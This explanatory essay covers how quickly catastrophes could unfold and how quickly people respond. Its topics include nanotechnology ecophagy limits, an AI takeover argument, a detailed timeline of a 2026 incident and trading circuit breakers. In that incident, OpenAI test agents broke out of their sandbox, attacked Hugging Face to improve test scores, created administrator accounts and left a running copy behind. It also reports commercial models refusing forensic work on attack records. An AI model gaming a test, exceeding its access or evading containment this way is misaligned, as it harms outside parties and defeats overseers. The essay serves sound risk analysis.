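If machines could copy themselves in 100 seconds using any living matter as raw material, simple exponential growth would let them consume every living thing on Earth in about two hours. Freitas called this *ecophagy*, or eating the environment, and examined what would slow it down. Machines that drifted on the wind from a single starting place would need nearly a month to spread around the world. He found that waste heat was the strictest limit in most cases.

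Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 megajoules (MJ), roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. Freitas multiplied this by the mass of all living things, about 5 trillion tonnes, to get a total of 5 × 10²³ joules. The planet would have to radiate this heat into space on top of the heat it already gets from the Sun. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the shortest time t for the last doubling is

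t = 5 × 10²³ / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds.

T is the temperature of the Earth's surface in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and the last number is the power of the sunlight in watts. This simple model leaves out greenhouse gases and starts the Earth at 281 kelvins. If the temperature rises to 285, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months. The other figures in the table come from Freitas's results.

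| Warming of the Earth's surface | Shortest last doubling at 100 MJ per kilogram | Shortest last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39°C | 6 to 7 weeks | about 1 hour |
| 92°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Faster copying releases the same heat in less time, which makes the machines easier to detect. If they had to keep the Earth from warming by more than 19°C, heat would begin to slow their growth when they made up only 0.001% of living matter. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months instead of half an hour.

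Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could provide early detection in every scenario he examined. But a 4°C rise in global temperature would itself be a catastrophe, so people would need to find the machines by smaller, local signs long before then. The right-hand column also shows how much the results depend on the energy estimate. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

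Freitas found that carbon and light, rather than heat, would limit machines powered by sunlight, because these machines would add little heat. In one such scenario, about three and a half hours would pass between the first measurable dimming of sunlight and a complete blackout, though he thought dust counters might give earlier warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Freitas's figures for machines of this sort are neither an upper nor a lower bound. Freitas assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine, so his designs included heavy shielding that real machines might not need. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the shortest physically possible time to consume the biosphere is between three hours and thirty days. The low end looks doubtful for machines that feed on living matter. By Freitas's formula, consuming the biosphere in three hours at 100 MJ per kilogram would heat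 the Earth's surface to more than 1,000 kelvins, burning the material the machines feed on.

### The argument between Smalley and Drexler

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, was the best-known critic of Drexler's ideas. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that self-copying molecular assemblers could never work. Many nearby atoms take part when a chemical bond forms, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so there wouldn't be room for them, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. He also expected a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would stick to the finger that held it and couldn't be released where it was needed.

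In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that control every atom. He wrote that a machine would bring a reactive molecule to a chosen place on a larger structure, where it would attach through an ordinary chemical reaction, much as happens in a ribosome. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that such chemistry could not make steel or silicon crystals. He thought that without water, simply pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction. Drexler replied that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water, and would control reactions by positioning molecules precisely.

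Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger, since ribosomes work without them. Smalley's point about water is harder to answer, because ribosomes show that a molecular machine can assemble soft chains in a cell, but not that one could build diamond in a vacuum. Calculations suggest that some of the necessary reactions would work, and the Osaka experiment shows that people can move some atoms mechanically, but nobody has demonstrated a set of reactions that could build a whole machine this way.

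Drexler writes that stiff structures of this sort "will be among the most challenging synthetic targets". He studied them because their behaviour is easier to calculate than that of proteins. So the calculations are more reliable for machines that nobody knows how to make than for the protein machines that would have to come first. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed his work and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions that such systems would achieve.

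### Factories that don't roam

Much of the public fear of nanotechnology concerned tiny machines that escape and consume the environment, a danger Drexler had described in the 1980s. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful molecular manufacturing doesn't need such machines. The equipment could sit in a fixed factory and depend on purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside. A machine that could operate in the wild would also have to find its own raw materials and energy, which would make it much harder to design and less efficient at making products. They thought it very unlikely that anyone would build one by accident, though someone might do so deliberately.

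*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a factory of this type that Drexler designed in the early 1990s. None of its many specialised devices can copy itself, but together they can make every part of the factory, so the factory can expand or build another one. An ordinary automated industry would grow in the same way.

This makes an accident less likely, but it doesn't remove the danger in Yudkowsky's argument. An AI system with fixed molecular factories could still use them to make computers, robots or weapons in large quantities. The factories would be easier to stop than machines in the wild, since people could cut off their chemicals and power, but only until the factories could produce their own.

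### How long the experiments would take

Yudkowsky's estimate of a week depends more on how fast anyone could develop the machines than on how fast the machines could copy themselves. In the supplement to their book, he and Soares say their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop them, because they see development as mostly a thinking problem. They write that "we don't expect the experimentation and testing phase has to be all that long", and they expect AI systems to think at least 10,000 times faster than people.

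Suppose that developing the first molecular machine takes 50 rounds of work, and that in each round people think for three months and then run a week-long test. The project lasts about 13 years. If an AI system thinks 10,000 times faster, each three-month period shrinks to about 13 minutes, but the tests still take almost a year. Running many tests at once helps when they answer separate questions, but much less when each test depends on the result of the one before.

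To finish in a week, the system would have to replace nearly all these tests with calculation. The computation required by one of the most accurate standard methods in chemistry grows with the seventh power of a molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 2⁷, or 128. A faster method might be possible. Scientists once made similar arguments about protein folding, and AlphaFold avoided the problem by learning from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. But no comparable collection exists for machines that build diamond atom by atom, and creating one would take experiments.

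*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper by a supporter of the technology, estimates the minimum time needed to build up from a microscopic machine to a full-sized factory. The estimate is not a reliable total because it leaves out the time needed to find faults and redesign parts, though the paper suggests that this might be fairly quick for such a simple design. Nobody has built the microscopic machine that the estimate starts from. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experimental research on building with single atoms has progressed far too slowly to make a sudden breakthrough by AI seem likely. The essay drew on advice about these experiments from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham.

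Slow progress is weaker evidence than it looks, because very few people have worked on the problem. A later edition of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* says that governments spent billions on nanotechnology but put little of it into molecular manufacturing. A well-funded effort with capable AI might go much faster. Nobody has tried one, so we can't say whether it would take five years or fifty. Finishing in a week would require almost every design to work the first time, and even the best protein designers don't come close to that.

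### What the argument needs

For a system to change the world's infrastructure this way before people could respond, proteins or something similar would have to be able to build a first machine that follows instructions, and that machine or its successors would have to be able to build stronger and more general ones. The system would have to finish the necessary experiments before anyone understood what it was doing. The finished machines would then need enough energy and raw materials to keep growing without being detected.

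The claim that small machines can copy themselves quickly has the best support, because bacteria already do it. The claim that proteins can lead to much stronger machines is plausible, since cells use proteins to make bone and wood, but no laboratory has used proteins to develop a machine that can build whatever its designer wants. The least supported claim is that the experiments would take weeks rather than years, which is only Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess.

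If the experiments took ten years, people would have that long to notice the work, though they might mistake it for ordinary biochemistry. The growth that followed could still be too fast to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares's wider argument doesn't depend on this technology, and they deliberately left any general ability to build atom by atom out of the takeover story in their book.

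## How long people take to notice, understand and stop a change

People might have years to notice experiments on molecular machines and still misunderstand them, because noticing something is only the start of a response. Suppose someone smells gas in a block of flats. An engineer has to find the leak, somebody with authority over the building has to agree to cut off the supply, and someone has to reach the valve and close it. The engineer then has to test the air before anyone lights a stove. Response time is therefore roughly a sum:

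T = detection + diagnosis + decision + action + checking.

The sum is only rough because the stages can overlap. The FAA, for example, stopped departures nationwide before anyone knew what was wrong with its network. Stopping a system before diagnosing the fault makes sense when a needless stop would do little harm, such as when closing the gas valve leaves residents without a hot dinner, but it is much harder to justify if the same valve supplies a hospital's heating.

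### What makes each stage slow

A harmful change takes longest to detect when it looks like an ordinary one. Suppose a company's security software monitors a million events a day and wrongly raises an alarm about one in every thousand. If each of the 1,000 false alarms takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 20 people who do nothing else. With less sensitive software, the company would need fewer people but would miss more real attacks.

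How quickly people can diagnose a failure depends on how well they understand the system. Even Amazon's engineers, who had built their system themselves, needed 50 minutes to identify the missing addresses that caused its October 2025 failure.

The person with the authority to shut a system down often can't see the problem. A night technician may notice strange activity but need permission from a manager who is asleep. Whoever decides also knows that a shutdown is certain to cause immediate disruption, while the harm it prevents may never become visible.

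Acting can take minutes if one instruction reaches every machine, or days if technicians have to visit the machines in person, as many did after the CrowdStrike update. Checking is the easiest stage to cut short because everything seems to be working again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym and seem to have attacked the company to improve their results. Both companies published detailed accounts. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's August technical report, and all are in UTC.

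| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alarm leads OpenAI's staff to the test, but they advise that it needn't stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken over an internal system, and rebuilds it |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers |
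| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on those systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action; Hugging Face cuts network access that day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alarm alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |
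| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face first gave a misleading duration for the incident and later corrected it. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half. The longer figure includes preparations on other people's systems, which Hugging Face could hardly have seen.

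Even two and a half days was too long to contain the damage, because the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running their first command on a single machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines. This happened on a Saturday, so Hugging Face's staff would have had to notice the intrusion, understand it and act before Sunday morning to keep it small.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised warnings. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), nobody connected them during the attack, and the system ranked their urgency too low. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

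### More than people could read

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, in a summary quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The period from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July is just under 108 hours, so the average pace was

17,600 / 108 ≈ 163 actions an hour,

or one every 22 seconds. If a reviewer spent one minute on each action, reading them all would take 293 hours, more than seven working weeks.

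The pace varied widely around that average. The agents carried out 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 the next day, when they got into the production systems. Five people reading around the clock would not quite have kept up on 11 July, so a company working in eight-hour shifts would have needed about 16 people. Someone would also have had to separate the agents' actions from the normal traffic first.

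Most of the work would also have been tedious. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that most of the actions failed. An agent that can replace a failed attempt within seconds loses very little by failing, but a person still has to read each attempt to find out that it failed.

Hugging Face used AI for much of its response. A language model sorted the warnings and helped reveal the attack, and other AI agents then worked through the record of what the attackers had done. The company estimated in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this took hours instead of the usual days. That is believable, since most of the task was sorting and decoding text.

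Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of it because the records contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. It now advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before they need one.

Fast analysis can also be less reliable. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Reading the messages and files at one a minute would take one person more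 than half a year of full-time work. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable", and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

They also found that many of the agents' test runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine, so the agents' activity was already falling when Hugging Face cut them off. If the runs had continued, the defenders would have faced a larger attack on 13 July, and perhaps a longer one.

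SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the attack's novelty to the attacker's speed and independence rather than its methods. Ordinary precautions, such as giving each program only the access it needs, should therefore still have helped.

### Warnings that came weeks earlier

The agents' speed doesn't explain why OpenAI took so long. One of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, almost eight weeks before the company linked its agents to the attack. On 27 June, staff traced an alarm to the ExploitGym test, found the agents' message board, and advised that there was no need to stop. The agents didn't enter Hugging Face's production systems until two weeks later. The staff had detected the problem, understood part of it and had time to act, but they made the wrong decision.

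The response in early July failed at the checking stage. After the outage, OpenAI took the damaged system offline, rebuilt it, blocked the route its staff knew about, and resumed security tests on 7 July. On 6 July the agents had tried three times to reach outside addresses and failed each time, so a quick check that day would have suggested the repair had worked. The agents succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt system came online. OpenAI acknowledged that its incident-response leaders hadn't recognised the importance of the agents' messages to one another.

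After the next alarm, on 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. That is reasonable by the usual standards of computer security, but in that time the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems and created a new administrator account for themselves. Responders deleted that account about eight hours later. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 such accounts.

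OpenAI then had to make sure it had stopped everything. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of experimental models that had led the attack, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found another copy from the same family still running and shut that down too. OpenAI had missed this copy for several days, even though it owned the computers and knew what it was looking for.

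OpenAI's monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alarm is serious, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that hour, agents could carry out about 160 actions at the July agents' average pace, or 320 at the pace of 11 July. That is still a lot of actions, but an hour is much less than the 13 hours the July agents needed to extend their control.

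OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but it is easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened. Staff already had alarms before July, and one of them led to the advice to carry on.

Pausing whenever there is doubt suits a laboratory. If 99 alarms in 100 are false and each pause lasts an hour, the laboratory loses 99 hours of testing for every real problem it catches. A water company couldn't accept the same rule so easily, because its customers would lose their water unnecessarily 99 times for every real problem.

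### Why more organisations take longer

Hugging Face knew about the attack but didn't know that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI at first didn't know about the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to its own report, or on 16 July, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

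The alarm on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and nothing about it pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys that the agents had collected, and called the company to ask it to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. Its investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's systems. The companies identified the agents as the attacker only after sharing what they had found, about nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems.

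The delay on 20 July occurred because each company had to discover that the other held the information it was missing, although nobody was obviously slow. Dubach recommends that each organisation keep records that would let others reconstruct what happened, and have a tested way to contact anyone its experiments might harm. Companies could do both now, although lawyers may be reluctant to share records before they know who is liable.

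The table compares how long different groups took to respond to something urgent.

| Who had to respond | What they did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| One grid operator | PJM restored the balance after 3,800 MW of demand left its grid | 9 minutes |
| One agency | The FAA stopped departures nationwide | about 24 minutes |
| One company | Hugging Face cut off agents that had entered its production systems | about two and a half days |
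| Two companies | OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out whose agents they were | about nine days |
| A government regulator | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on a Covid vaccine after the trial results | almost a month |

The tasks weren't equally hard, so the table doesn't show that involving another organisation always adds a week. PJM's operators had rules and training for a sudden imbalance, and the FAA had stopped flights before. Hugging Face said it was facing something unlike anything it had handled. Preparation probably explains as much of the difference in response times as the number of people involved.

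### Governments and fixed schedules

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the vaccine example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and suggest that part of the delay came from a rule that the FDA must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Staff also had to study the data, so the rule can't explain the whole month. But staff can finish studying data sooner by working at night, which does nothing to shorten the notice period.

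MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up technological progress perhaps tenfold, while human thinking and official schedules speed up much less. They compare this with a century in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had run ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the United States had been given only 24 hours to decide, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

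AI advisers could shorten some of this by summarising evidence and working out each option's consequences. They would help less where people have to trust one another. Kennedy's colleagues already had photographs of the missiles in Cuba, and spent much of their time arguing about what to do and how the Soviet government would react.

Governments would also need to know who was responsible. For several days in July, neither Hugging Face nor the public knew whose agents had carried out the attack. Schneier thinks it would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A government that felt it had to retaliate quickly would have had to guess who was responsible, and many officials would have suspected a foreign state before an American company's security test. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, but the agents' last recorded action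 was on 13 July, so the police couldn't have stopped it by then.

### Between finding a flaw and repairing it

Organisations can shorten their response by removing weaknesses before anyone uses them, but repairs are slow too. The software company JFrog had confirmed by 29 July that it had fixed a flaw OpenAI's agents had used to reach the internet, about three weeks after the agents first got out. JFrog had not known about the flaw, so nobody could have installed a repair before the attack.

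Once a fix exists, the owner of each machine still has to install it. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, studied flaws that the US government had confirmed attackers were using. In its 2024 report on data breaches, it estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws after a fix became available, and that about 8% were still open after a year. Large-scale attempts to exploit such flaws typically appeared within five days. A 2021 CISA directive normally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix newly listed flaws, which is still longer than attackers typically took.

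These figures predate agents that can find and use flaws by themselves, so attackers may now take less than five days. The agents at OpenAI also used a recently published Linux flaw that the company hadn't yet fixed on the machine running them.

Fifty days is long compared with the changes described earlier. The Toronto laboratory worm doubled about every day and a half, so in that time it could in principle double 33 times, though it would run out of vulnerable machines long before then. An owner who repairs a machine on day 30 is probably too late to protect it from this worm, though the repair still helps against later ones.

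Owners have reasons to delay installing security updates. They may have to restart the machine, which is easy for an office laptop and expensive for a chemical plant that runs for months without a break. A bad update can also do more harm than the flaw it is meant to fix, so careful owners test updates first. If they tested every urgent update for three days instead of three weeks, attackers would have less time to exploit the flaws, but owners would probably install more bad updates.

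AI can speed up finding a flaw, writing the repair and testing it. It helps much less with old equipment whose maker has gone out of business. If AI speeds up attacks and software repairs by the same factor, owners with modern software may be no worse off, but those who depend on old equipment would face faster attacks without much faster repairs.

### Changes that everyone can see

Factories and data centres are hard to hide during construction, so people spend most of the response time deciding whether the project is dangerous and who has the right to stop it, which can take years.

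If an automated industry doubled in size every year and a parliament took three years to pass a law about it, the industry would be eight times its original size when the law took effect. It would probably also have more employees, customers and supporters in government. This could happen without anyone acting in secret or any machine moving too fast for people to see.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the American research organisation RAND, considers whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate overheating of the climate. The climate route shows how the physical scale of a project can warn people about it. Someone would have to manufacture and release very large amounts of powerful greenhouse gases, and plants on that scale need raw materials, electricity and lorries, so people would have many chances to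 ask what the gas was for.

An engineered disease would give much less physical warning, because a laboratory fits inside an ordinary building. Size therefore helps people notice only those dangers that have to be large from the start. It helps less if the equipment has an innocent purpose, since an inspector at a robot factory would expect to see robots.

### Switching off networks and power

Governments that noticed late would have few options left that weren't drastic. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer studied ways to respond to an AI system that has spread around the world outside anyone's control. According to Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Vermeer analysed three options: specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.

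The pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploding above the atmosphere. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse could damage hospitals' computers as well as a rogue system's, along with the electrical equipment that people would need for recovery. Each explosion would affect only part of the world, so reaching a system that had spread everywhere would take many explosions, some over countries that hadn't agreed to them. It is hard to see how a government could do this without others thinking that a nuclear war had begun.

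Shutting down the internet is less violent but difficult to arrange worldwide, because it consists of tens of thousands of networks with different owners and no one can turn them all off. A single government can shut down the internet in its own country quickly if it controls the companies that run the networks. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet within about an hour and kept it off for five days. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost at no less than about $90 million, and Egypt depended on the internet far less then than most countries do now.

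The people responding to the emergency would lose their connections too. In July 2022, a faulty change at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit-card payments stopped across much of the country and some emergency calls failed. Many of Rogers's engineers relied on the same network to reach each other and the equipment, so they took longer to find the fault. Before a deliberate shutdown, responders would need to set up and test a separate way to communicate.

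An AI system in a data centre with its own power could keep running if the internet were shut down, though it couldn't easily spread or control distant machines. Specialised AI tools for finding and disabling it could act faster than people and do less damage than a shutdown. But people would have to trust these tools with wide access to the world's computers just after losing control of another AI system with such access.

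In a paper published in May 2026, Gruetzemacher tries to match the response to the kind of incident. The response follows roughly the same order as in ordinary computer security: detect the problem, verify it, contain it, remove the threat and recover. He separates accidents, such as several AI systems getting into a harmful cycle, from cases in which a system deliberately resists control. An accident may end once people or automatic brakes cut the connection between the systems. A system that resists would adapt, so he recommends progressively stronger measures, with officials deciding on each step.

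The mildest steps include closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. More severe steps include closing networks and denying the system computing power. At the top of his scale, governments would shut down power and factories, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse. He warns that shutting down digital systems could cause a supply chain catastrophe, and that losing electricity could affect equipment that keeps billions of people alive. For most of them, this equipment is presumably water pumps and food refrigeration rather than hospital machines.

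Whether such a step is worthwhile depends on how late it comes. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, q the chance that a shutdown would still stop it, C the harm it would prevent and H the harm it would cause. The shutdown is worth ordering if

p × q × C > H.

Suppose the catastrophe would be 50 times worse than the shutdown. A shutdown is then justified only if the chance that the threat is real (p) multiplied by the chance that a shutdown would work (q) is above 2%. On the first day, officials might think p is 5% and q is 80%, which gives 4%. By the fifth day they are 90% sure the threat is real, but the system has spread so widely that a shutdown has only a 2% chance of working. That gives 1.8%, so they would expect a shutdown to do more harm than it prevents.

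The right time to act was therefore the first day, when the alarm was probably false. An official who ordered the shutdown then would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Each mistaken shutdown would hurt the public for no visible reason, and very few politicians would stay in office after two of them.

Gruetzemacher's best proposal is to reduce H in advance. If countries stored more food and medicine and had backup power, a shutdown would do less harm, and leaders would be more willing to order one. In the example, halving H lowers the threshold to 1%, so acting on the fifth day would be worthwhile after all. These preparations would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify to voters who don't believe in rogue AI.

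He leaves detection and verification out of his framework and argues that the response should still work even if they work poorly. This seems doubtful, because late detection leaves less time for containment. He acknowledges in a footnote that some incidents could happen faster than people can decide what to do.

Governments would also have to decide when to turn everything back on. Gruetzemacher argues that they must remove the threat first, since a system that survived on a few machines could spread again as soon as the connections returned. The system might leave dormant copies on ordinary devices. OpenAI needed nine days after 20 July to find one overlooked copy on its own computers, and that copy wasn't hidden. A country couldn't keep its power off for nine days while people searched all its computers.

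## Safeguards that act without waiting for people

Some changes finish before anyone can respond, however well prepared. This was true in financial markets before language models existed, because by 2010 computers were doing much of the trading. Even trained staff could not react in milliseconds, so exchanges built delays and automatic stops into trading, much as grid operators had done with load shedding.

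### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down about 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated this "flash crash" together. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a mutual fund company had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. These contracts, called E-minis, track the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The seller's software aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

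A rule that ties sales to trading volume can raise the very volume it responds to. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts the software sold and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the software sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had at the start. Suppose each contract the software sold changed hands 12 times within a minute. Because the software sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, each contract it sold in one minute would lead it to sell 0.09 × 12 = 1.08 in the next. Its sales would grow by 8% a minute even if nobody else wanted to sell.

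At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard does this when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant six index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders can add, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes. After the pause, the price stopped falling and soon began to rise, although the mutual fund company's software kept selling until about 2:51.

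Five seconds is too short for a person to do much, but it gave other firms' software time to place buy orders. The exchange also didn't need to know the cause for the pause to work. Researchers still disagree about how much the big sale mattered, and whether a London trader, Navinder Sarao, contributed with orders he intended to cancel.

One recovery isn't enough to prove that the pause caused it. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that futures stopped falling at that moment while shares, which had no equivalent pause, kept falling. The comparison is useful evidence, although the company was praising its own product.

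Many firms that traded shares had software that automatically paused trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for errors. These pauses were sensible for each firm, but they made the crash worse because hardly any buyers remained when many firms stopped together. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. Spain's wind and solar plants had a similar effect on the grid in 2025 when they disconnected one after another. The exchanges could at least undo the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m.

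### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, had no automatic stop for the system that failed on 1 August 2012. A few days earlier, Knight had begun installing new software on eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched this program on.

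When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old program, which no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but going over the limit didn't stop the trading. Knight ended up with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. If the positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost 7% of the final total. If trading had stopped at the limit and Knight had lost the same percentage, it would have lost about $140,000.

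Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alarms and staff didn't usually read them. After the trouble began, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began running the old program too. Going back to an earlier version is often the safest repair, as it was for Microsoft's cloud in October 2025, but this helps only if the earlier version is safe.

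Knight had also installed the software in stages over several days, but this gave no warning because no orders using the new setting arrived until 1 August. A year earlier, after losing almost $7.5 million through a different trading error, Knight had fixed the system responsible without checking whether its other systems needed a general limit.

### What trading halts cost

Since 1988, US exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a large fall in prices. They weren't triggered during the flash crash because prices fell by about 9% and the first threshold was 10%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because the crash happened after 2:30 p.m., when that threshold no longer applied.

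The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the present rules for halting stock trading permanent. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. If the index falls 20%, trading stops for the day.

Individual shares have separate brakes. The first version, introduced after the flash crash, stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), it stopped trading in large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of a mistaken trade, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly. In 2013 exchanges began replacing it with a rule that blocks trades outside a moving price band. Trading can continue inside the band and pauses only if the price stays at the edge. This design is usually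 better because it prevents extreme actions without stopping ordinary ones.

The market-wide breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid spread. On 16 March, prices crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, and the index ended the day down 12% despite the halt. Exchanges and trading firms concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. The SEC also saw no harm, but found the evidence of calming "not conclusive".

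Halts trap people who urgently need to sell, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found no such rush before the March 2020 halts. But in China, new rules in January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once. On 7 January, prices reached the second threshold within minutes of trading resuming, and the whole session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rules after four trading days.

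A halt also has to last long enough for whoever needs to use it. A five-second halt can help trading software, but people need longer to read the news. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short after a major event.

### Brakes for software, power and water

Infrastructure has similar safeguards, though few plants can undo a mistake as the exchanges did. The table gives rough judgements of how well each safeguard would work against an accident, a human attacker and a capable AI agent that plans how to get around it.

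| Safeguard | Main effect | Accident | Human attacker | Capable AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release with automatic reversal | Slower change, faster response | Strong if the fault appears early | Weak if the harm can wait | Weak if the harm can wait |
| Separate networks | Slower change | Strong | Fairly strong | Moderate, since people can carry things across |
| Physical safety systems | Faster response | Strong | Strong against damage, weak against stoppages | The same, if software can't alter them |
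| Manual operation | Quicker recovery | Strong if staff practise | Strong if staff practise | Moderate, especially if many sites fail together |
| Limits on accounts and instructions | Slower change | Strong | Moderate | Weak if the agent can obtain many accounts |

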